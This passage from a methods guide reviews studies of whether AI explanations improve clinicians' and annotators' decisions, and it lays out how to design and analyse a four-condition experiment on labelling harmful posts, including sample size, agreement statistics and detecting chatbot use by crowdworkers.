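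The count for decisions also includes improvements that came from the AI's prediction rather than the explanation, because some studies compared doctors who had AI advice with explanations to doctors who had no AI. In one study that the review describes as positive, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a map of the areas of the scan that influenced the prediction. The 0.8-point gain from the map was not statistically significant. When the map led the neurosurgeons to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

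Other studies in the review also separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. Sixteen orthopaedists were no more accurate when an AI's predictions came with coloured maps. In a breast cancer study, 28 clinicians became less accurate as the explanations grew more detailed, but their trust did not change. The review also mentions an experiment with 92 radiologists, in which maps of the areas that influenced the AI's suggestions did not reduce overreliance on wrong ones, even with numerical details added.

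The same maps had no visible effect in an emergency department, where 45 physicians used an AI system on chest X-rays during their normal work. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. Only four of the 51 studies took place in real or nearly real clinical work, so it is hard to know how typical this result is.

Explanations that make doctors compare possibilities have had better results. Ten clinicians made more accurate decisions when given arguments for and against a diagnosis than when given a single prediction. In another study, 16 readers' accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% when they were shown similar past cases. ChatGPT-5's descriptions of all four answers also helped students with law questions, possibly because they encouraged comparison. But the medical studies were small, and similar images increased overreliance in the bee experiment.

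Explanations can also improve decisions without making professionals more confident. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which 223 physicians received advice while diagnosing chest X-rays, some of which had marks showing the evidence for the advice. The 117 who specialised in internal or emergency medicine were more accurate with the marks (*p* = 0.042). The 106 radiologists did not improve significantly, and neither group's confidence in its diagnoses changed noticeably. The improvement is uncertain, and according to the study's title it came from correct advice. If it is real, a researcher who measured only confidence would have wrongly concluded that the marks were useless.

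The review by Ud Din and colleagues has no category for agreement between clinicians. The hip-fracture study measured agreement but did not isolate the effect of explanations. The fraud and melanoma studies compared advice with and without explanations but did not report whether explanations made people's decisions more alike.

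## How to design and analyse a sound study

None of the labelling studies described so far measured confidence, agreement and accuracy together while separating the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. A single experiment could do all of this. Suppose a team wants to know whether a model's explanations help people label social media posts. The model reads each post, decides whether it breaks a written policy on harmful content, and gives a reason in a sentence or two.

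### Four conditions

The team needs four groups of annotators, who differ only in what they see beside each post.

| Condition | What annotators see | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| No help | The post alone | Shows how well people do unaided, and how often they make the model's mistakes without having seen its verdict |
| Prediction only | The model's verdict | Tests whether the verdict alone accounts for any change |
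| Empty explanation | The verdict and a sentence with no relevant content | Tests whether any text would have had the same effect |
| Real explanation | The verdict and the model's explanation | Tests the explanation method |

The main comparison is between the real explanation and the prediction alone. If the explanation screen shows the model's confidence, every other screen with a prediction must show it too. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) recommends the prediction with the model's confidence as the baseline, because it is harder to beat than the prediction alone.

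For its empty explanations, *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used real explanations that belonged to other items. These described weekly forecasts of a household's electricity use, all based on the same nine features, so a swapped explanation still sounded relevant. In a study of posts, a swapped explanation might mention a slur that the post doesn't contain. Annotators would notice, and the condition would test a faulty explanation instead of an empty one. A sentence such as "The wording of this post matches patterns found in content that breaks the policy" is safer, if it is about as long as the real explanations.

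In Lukassen and colleagues' experiment, language models acted as readers and judged how large the error in each forecast was. Their average confidence, out of 5, was 3.81 without an explanation, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with a swapped one, while accuracy hardly changed. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that confidence rose because text was present, not because of what it said. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because the rise with swapped explanations narrowly missed statistical significance and the experiment did not test people.

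An empty explanation may not be a neutral baseline. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), crowdworkers practised chess puzzles with an AI assistant and then solved others alone. The assistant's explanations either named the tactic or said something like "This move is the most advantageous." Test scores, which rewarded few moves and fast play, averaged 0.129 after real explanations, 0.102 after empty ones and 0.110 after none. Only the difference between real and empty explanations was statistically significant. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups. A team that used only empty explanations as a control would have measured a larger benefit from real ones than a team that used no explanations as a control.

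Empty explanations may also raise agreement between annotators. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) mentions a study in which people agreed with an AI classifier much more often when given empty explanations than when given none.

### Choosing the posts and fixing the answers

The study needs a task where help could matter. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues reviewed 53 datasets used in research on explanations and found only 17 suitable for studying how people rely on a model. The rest had no realistic use or inputs, were so easy that nobody would need help, or came with too little information to judge their suitability. A small pilot in which people work without help will show whether they find the posts hard enough.

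The sample must also contain enough of the model's mistakes. If the model is right about 90% of posts, a random sample of 120 will include only about 12 that it gets wrong. The team could instead choose 80 posts that the model gets right and 40 that it gets wrong, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless posts in each set. The team could then also separate harmful posts that the model missed from harmless ones that it flagged.

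The average effect of explanations depends on how often the model is wrong, so a sample chosen so that a third of the model's verdicts are wrong will not give the average to expect in practice. The team should report the effect separately for cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong, then weight the two by how often each occurs in practice. The weighted average is still an estimate, because annotators may trust a model less when a third of its verdicts are wrong.

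Choosing posts on which the model seems wrong also picks out errors in the answer key. Say 20 of 1,000 posts have the wrong label in the key, and the model labels 95% of all posts correctly. It will disagree with the key on 49 posts where the model is wrong and on 19 where the key is wrong, so 28% of the model's apparent mistakes will be errors in the key.

Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues asked people with legal or administrative training to check claims about contracts that their model had got wrong. Several participants disputed the official answers, so one of the researchers rechecked 29 cases and changed the answer in 11, which raised the participants' F1 on those cases from 34.9% to 79.4%. But the researcher had read the participants' reasoning first and changed an answer only when the new one matched theirs, so the higher score may overstate how well they did.

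To avoid this, the team should settle the answers before anyone takes part. Three policy specialists could label every candidate post independently, without seeing the model's verdict, and then discuss their disagreements. A post they still can't agree on has no fixed answer, so it should not count towards accuracy. The team could analyse such posts separately to see whether explanations suppress reasonable disagreement. It should also report their number, because leaving them out makes the scored posts easier than the ones moderators see at work.

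### One condition each, or all four

Differences between annotators largely cancel out if every annotator works in all four conditions, but they add noise if each works in only one. For example, if annotators' accuracy has a standard deviation of 8 points, the average accuracy of two groups of 40 could differ by 3.5 points by chance alone.

But people who see the same post twice may remember their first answer, and they improve with practice or get tired. Schuff recommends varying the order of conditions, for instance with a Latin square. Here, the team would divide the posts into four sets and rotate them across the conditions. Nobody would see a post twice, every set would appear in every condition, and each condition would come first, second, third and last equally often.

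Rotation spreads order effects evenly but does not remove them. In the chess experiment, what people learned from the real explanations still helped them after the explanations were removed. An annotator who has learned from an explanation that a certain number is code for a hateful slogan will spot it later without help, so the no-help condition is no longer a fair comparison. Opinions of the model can also carry over. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 clinical participants judged 20 chest X-rays in each condition and were told repeatedly that every condition used a different AI model. This may keep people's trust in one system from affecting their trust in the next, but it doesn't stop them from using what they learned in earlier conditions.

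For harmful posts, it is better for each annotator to work in only one condition, because good explanations are likely to teach them something they would carry into the next. The team might recruit 160 annotators and randomly assign 40 to each condition. Each would label 30 of the 120 posts, including ten that the model got wrong, so every post would get ten labels in each condition. Everyone would first label ten other posts without help, giving the team a rough measure of each person's skill that they can use to adjust for some of the differences between annotators.

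### Recruiting annotators and running the sessions

If the explanations are meant for trained moderators, the team should recruit trained moderators or state that its results may not apply to them. Crowdworkers should at least pass a short test on the policy. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues recruited people in legal roles and checked in a small trial that they could do the task alone.

Their attention checks were simple multiple-choice questions about each contract. The equivalent here might be a question about what a post says, asked before any help appears. The rules for excluding people must not depend on how well they do the task itself. In the chess experiment, Shymanski and colleagues removed test attempts that were unfinished, took over five minutes or contained more than ten mistakes, which cut the number from 371 to 208. An explanation might cause or prevent poor results, so removing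 them can hide or create an effect.

Annotators who know that the team built the explanations and hopes they will work may also report more confidence than they feel, to please the researcher. The instructions should describe the study as one about labelling posts, use the same wording in every group and say that the model can be wrong. It also helps if each person sees only one condition and cannot tell what the team is comparing. A bonus for correct labels gives people a reason to follow the evidence rather than the researcher's wishes.

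For each post, annotators choose a label and then rate how likely it is to be correct, from 50% to 100% in steps of ten. They must give this rating before they learn the answer, since afterwards it would partly reflect the result. Feedback can also change later decisions. When Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues added feedback, people were right more often on the items that the model got right (84.2%, up from 77.3%). The study team should therefore not give annotators feedback.

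A person may make the same mistake as the model without being influenced by it. Some researchers therefore ask for an answer before showing the model's label. This shows who changed their mind, but people may be reluctant to abandon an answer they have already given. A study with four groups doesn't need this first answer, because the no-help group shows how often people make the same mistakes on their own.

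### Why 266 judgements can be worth 35

Judgements of the same post are not independent. If a post contains an obscure code word, most annotators will misjudge it, and a tenth wrong answer adds little information to the first nine. The intraclass correlation measures how similar judgements of the same post are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than judgements of different posts, and 1 if everyone always judges a post the same way.

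The word-cloud study by Garg and colleagues had 14 annotators and 19 items, or 266 judgements if everyone judged every item. A formula from survey research gives the number of independent judgements that would be equally informative:

effective sample size = number of judgements / (1 + (judgements per item − 1) × intraclass correlation)

With an intraclass correlation of 0.5, 266 judgements in groups of 14 have an effective sample size of 266 / (1 + 13 × 0.5) = 266 / 7.5, or about 35. If 78% of the judgements were correct, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points, rather than the 5 or so calculated by treating the judgements as independent.

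Doubling the number of annotators to 28 would raise the effective sample size only to 37, and no number of annotators could raise it above 38. Doubling the number of posts would raise it to 71. A team with a fixed budget should therefore usually pay for more posts rather than more annotations per post.

The formula applies to a result from a single condition. The loss is smaller when comparing two groups that judge the same posts, because a hard post is hard for both groups. The loss then depends on how much the effect of the explanations varies from post to post. The formula also does not account for the dependence among several judgements made by the same annotator.

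### Comparing two alphas

The team can get an interval for the difference between two alphas by resampling:

1. Draw 120 posts at random from the original 120, putting each one back after drawing it. Some posts will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Take all the labels that the drawn posts received in both conditions.
3. Calculate alpha for each condition from these labels, including expected disagreement, and subtract one from the other.
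4. Repeat this several thousand times.
5. Sort the differences and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%. What remains is a 95% interval for the difference.

If the interval excludes zero, the team has good evidence that agreement differs between the conditions. Each draw must use the same posts for both conditions, or the calculation will lose the benefit of a paired comparison.

In the earlier example with two moderators, alpha rose from 0.21 to 0.81 with balanced explanations, but ten posts are too few to measure the rise precisely. If the one post that still divided the moderators had also divided them before, the interval for the rise would run from about 0 to about 1.2.

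Resampling posts shows how the result might change with other posts but the same annotators. To draw conclusions about other annotators, the team must also resample people. This is essential when different people work in each condition, as here, because one group may contain more like-minded people. On each repetition, the team resamples the posts and draws 40 annotators with replacement from each group. If everyone had worked in both conditions, the team would keep both sets of labels together for each person it drew.

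When resampling draws the same annotator twice, the two copies always agree, so the calculation must leave out those pairs. Otherwise, a group of seven annotators with an alpha of 0.55 would seem to have one of about 0.61. Resampling also can't make up for having very few annotators, since three people reveal little about how much annotators in general differ.

### Models for accuracy and confidence

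A mixed-effects model estimates the effect of a condition while allowing for the fact that some posts are harder and some annotators more skilled. For accuracy, it could take this form:

log-odds of a correct label = baseline + condition + model wrong + (condition × model wrong) + annotator + post

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of being right to the chance of being wrong. The "annotator" and "post" terms adjust the prediction for each person and each post. The term in brackets is the most important result in the study because it shows whether explanations have a different effect when the model is wrong. The team can add each person's score on the ten practice posts as another predictor.

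The model should also let the effect of explanations vary from post to post, since an explanation may clarify one post and mislead people about another. Otherwise, the interval around the estimated effect may be too narrow.

Confidence ratings are ordered steps, so they need a different model, such as the ordinal mixed model that Lukassen and colleagues used for their ratings. This model estimates how a condition changes the odds of choosing a given step or higher. The usual version assumes that the odds ratio is the same at every step, and the team should check this assumption.

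Comparing confidence on wrong answers between conditions can mislead, because the two sets of wrong answers may differ. Suppose people make 30 mistakes without explanations, and are unsure (50% confident) about 20 of them and certain (100%) about the other ten. With explanations, they get ten of the unsure ones right and nothing else changes. Average confidence on wrong answers rises from 67% to 75%, although nobody has become surer of a mistake. Comparing confidence on the posts that the model got wrong avoids this problem, because those posts are the same in every condition.

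A result that is not statistically significant does not show that explanations have no effect. Lukassen and colleagues handled this well by deciding which effects on accuracy were too small to matter (odds ratios between 0.84 and 1.20). Their first experiment compared readers who had the explanations and other information about the model with readers who had neither. They detected no benefit, but they could not rule one out, because the probability that the effect was too small to matter was only 35%.

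### How many posts and annotators

Schuff recommends a study large enough to have at least an 80% chance of detecting the effect of interest. Standard calculators usually assume that judgements are independent, in which case detecting a rise in accuracy from 75% to 80% takes about 1,100 judgements in each condition. The study planned here has 1,200, but only 400 of them concern posts that the model got wrong. Even if those 400 judgements were independent, the study could reliably detect only changes of about 10 percentage points or more on these posts.

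Simulation gives a more realistic estimate of how many posts and annotators a study needs. The team uses a pilot to estimate how much posts and annotators vary, and chooses the smallest effect that would matter in practice. It then simulates a thousand datasets with that effect and analyses each one exactly as it plans to analyse the real data. If fewer than 800 of the analyses detect the effect, the team adds posts or annotators to the simulated design and tries again. It can simulate the comparison of alphas in the same way.

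### Reading the three results together

The table compares real explanations with the prediction alone. "Flat" means that the interval is narrow enough to exclude any change that would matter.

| Confidence | Agreement | Accuracy | Most likely account | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Up | The explanations made the evidence clearer, or people copied a model that is better than they are | Accuracy on the model's mistakes |
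| Up | Up | Flat | People exchanged their own mistakes for the model's | Agreement with the model's label on items it got wrong |
| Up | Up | Down | Overreliance | The same, and confidence on those items |
| Up | Not up | Up | People corrected mistakes that they used to share | Accuracy post by post, and how often people used each label |
| Up | Not up | Flat | Reassurance from having a reason to read | Comparison with the empty explanation |
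| Up | Not up | Down | The explanations misled some people but not others | How often each annotator followed the model |
| Not up | Up | Up | The explanations helped, but also showed people how hard the posts are | Whether confidence separates right from wrong labels better |
| Not up | Up | Flat | People followed the model without being convinced | Agreement with the model's label on items it got wrong |
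| Not up | Up | Down | People deferred to the model against their own judgement | The same, and a follow-up study that asks for a first answer |
| Not up | Not up | Up | People corrected shared mistakes but remained unsure | Accuracy post by post, and discrimination |
| Not up | Not up | Flat | No effect, or opposite effects that cancel out | Accuracy where the model is right and where it is wrong |
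| Not up | Not up | Down | The explanations confused or distracted people | Time per post, comments, and comparison with the empty explanation |

Explanations can raise accuracy without raising agreement. For example, if 90% of people get a deceptive post wrong and explanations reduce this to 50%, accuracy on that post rises by 40 points, while the chance that two people agree falls from 82% to 50%.

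The most common check is how often people give the model's label on posts where that label is wrong. Suppose they do so 35% of the time with no help, 50% with the prediction alone, 51% with an empty explanation and 60% with a real one. Showing the prediction then adds 15 points of overreliance, and the content of the explanations adds about another 9. If the figure with real explanations were 40% instead, the explanations would be helping people reject wrong labels, even if average confidence had fallen.

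### Annotators who use a language model

All of this assumes that people do the labelling. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, tested this with a short survey about drones, which 250 people in the United States took in July and August 2025. They flagged participants who had copied questions and pasted text from elsewhere, had pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted to using AI. They flagged 8% of participants in the basic version of the survey on Prolific, a platform popular with academic researchers, and 83.7% of participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

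Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used a language model, and they looked only at written answers, so their figures can't be used to estimate how many people would use one to choose labels. Still, in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written text from crowdworkers reported seeing responses from language models. Of those 44, 13.6% had kept such responses without treating them differently.

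Many annotators may consult the same few chatbots, which would undermine a study of agreement. In Xu and Malkin's survey, the suspected AI answers were much more similar to each other than the remaining answers were. If 84% of annotators took their labels from one chatbot, about 70% of all pairs would consist of two people who had asked it, and alpha would mostly measure how consistently the chatbot answers. Random assignment spreads these people across the conditions, but they may use chatbots more in some conditions than in others. Annotators given no help have the most reason to ask a chatbot, and those who do are no longer working unaided. The team should therefore compare the share of annotators flagged for suspected chatbot use across conditions.

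Older safeguards catch only some AI use. The suspected AI users took longer than other participants, so a filter for fast work would have missed many of them. Only 67% of them answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the others, even though chatbots could answer it easily. Perhaps they used AI for the written answers and clicked through the rest. A simple open question worked surprisingly well. When asked for the shape of a red ball, 41% of suspected users wrote more than one word, compared with 6% of the others.

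Attempts to stop participants from using AI had mixed results. Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants to avoid AI, and none were flagged for using it. Four of 50 were flagged in the basic version, but a difference that small could be chance. On Mechanical Turk, where they disabled copying and pasting, at least 27.5% of participants may still have used a language model, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

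The team could ask annotators not to use AI, record copying and pasting with their consent, and ask for a written reason on a few posts. It should also ask directly whether the respondent is an AI. In trials that Xu and Malkin ran after collecting their data, programs that control a web browser often identified themselves as AI and declined to take part. Such programs were not yet generally available during the data collection.

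### Language models in place of annotators

Some researchers now deliberately use language models as participants because they are cheap and quick. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, compared 14 models with people on versions of five published studies. They tested only whether a model put the explanation types, or in one study a set of suggested actions, in the same order as people had, and did not expect its scores to match people's.

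The measure was a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. It averaged 0.65 and ranged from 0.31 to 0.88 across models. Newer or larger models did not always score higher; for example, GPT-5 mini scored 0.88 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.71.

These results are less impressive than they look. Three of the five studies compared only three conditions, which have six possible orders. A random order has a one in six chance of matching the human order exactly, and half of all orders have a correlation of at least 0.5 with it. The human order is also uncertain. In one of the studies, the three groups of people scored 63.6%, 61.4% and 59.0%, so another sample of people might have produced a different order.

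One of the original studies included a text classification task, but the models did so well at it without explanations that there was little left to improve. Kenny and colleagues left the task out of their main results and advise extra caution with text classification, which includes labelling harmful posts.

None of the five comparisons tested whether language models reproduce people's confidence in their decisions or their agreement with each other. There is good reason to doubt that models would reproduce agreement. Repeated answers from one model differ only because of randomness in how it generates text, and Kenny and colleagues note that this variation does not establish that the model reproduces the differences between people. An alpha calculated from 40 runs of a model would measure the model's consistency, not how much 40 moderators would agree.

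Kenny and colleagues suggest using their method to complement existing measures and to decide which explanations to try on people, not to replace user testing. Before the pilot, simulated annotators could help this team find unclear instructions or rule out a clearly unhelpful explanation method. All labels in the final analysis should come from human annotators.

### What to preregister and report

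Before collecting data, the team should publish a plan that states:

- the four conditions, the exact wording of the empty explanations and the main comparison
- how it chose the posts, how many the model got wrong and who fixed the correct answers
- the number of posts and annotators, with the simulation behind them
- the rules for excluding people, including suspected AI users
- the statistical models and the smallest effects that would matter

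The published results should include:

- accuracy and confidence in every condition, separately for posts the model got right and wrong
- how often people gave the model's label when it was wrong
- calibration and discrimination, as well as average confidence
- alpha, percentage agreement and the share of each label in every condition, with an interval for each difference in alpha
- the number of people excluded from each condition, and the results with them included
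- every individual label and rating, without names, so that others can repeat the analysis
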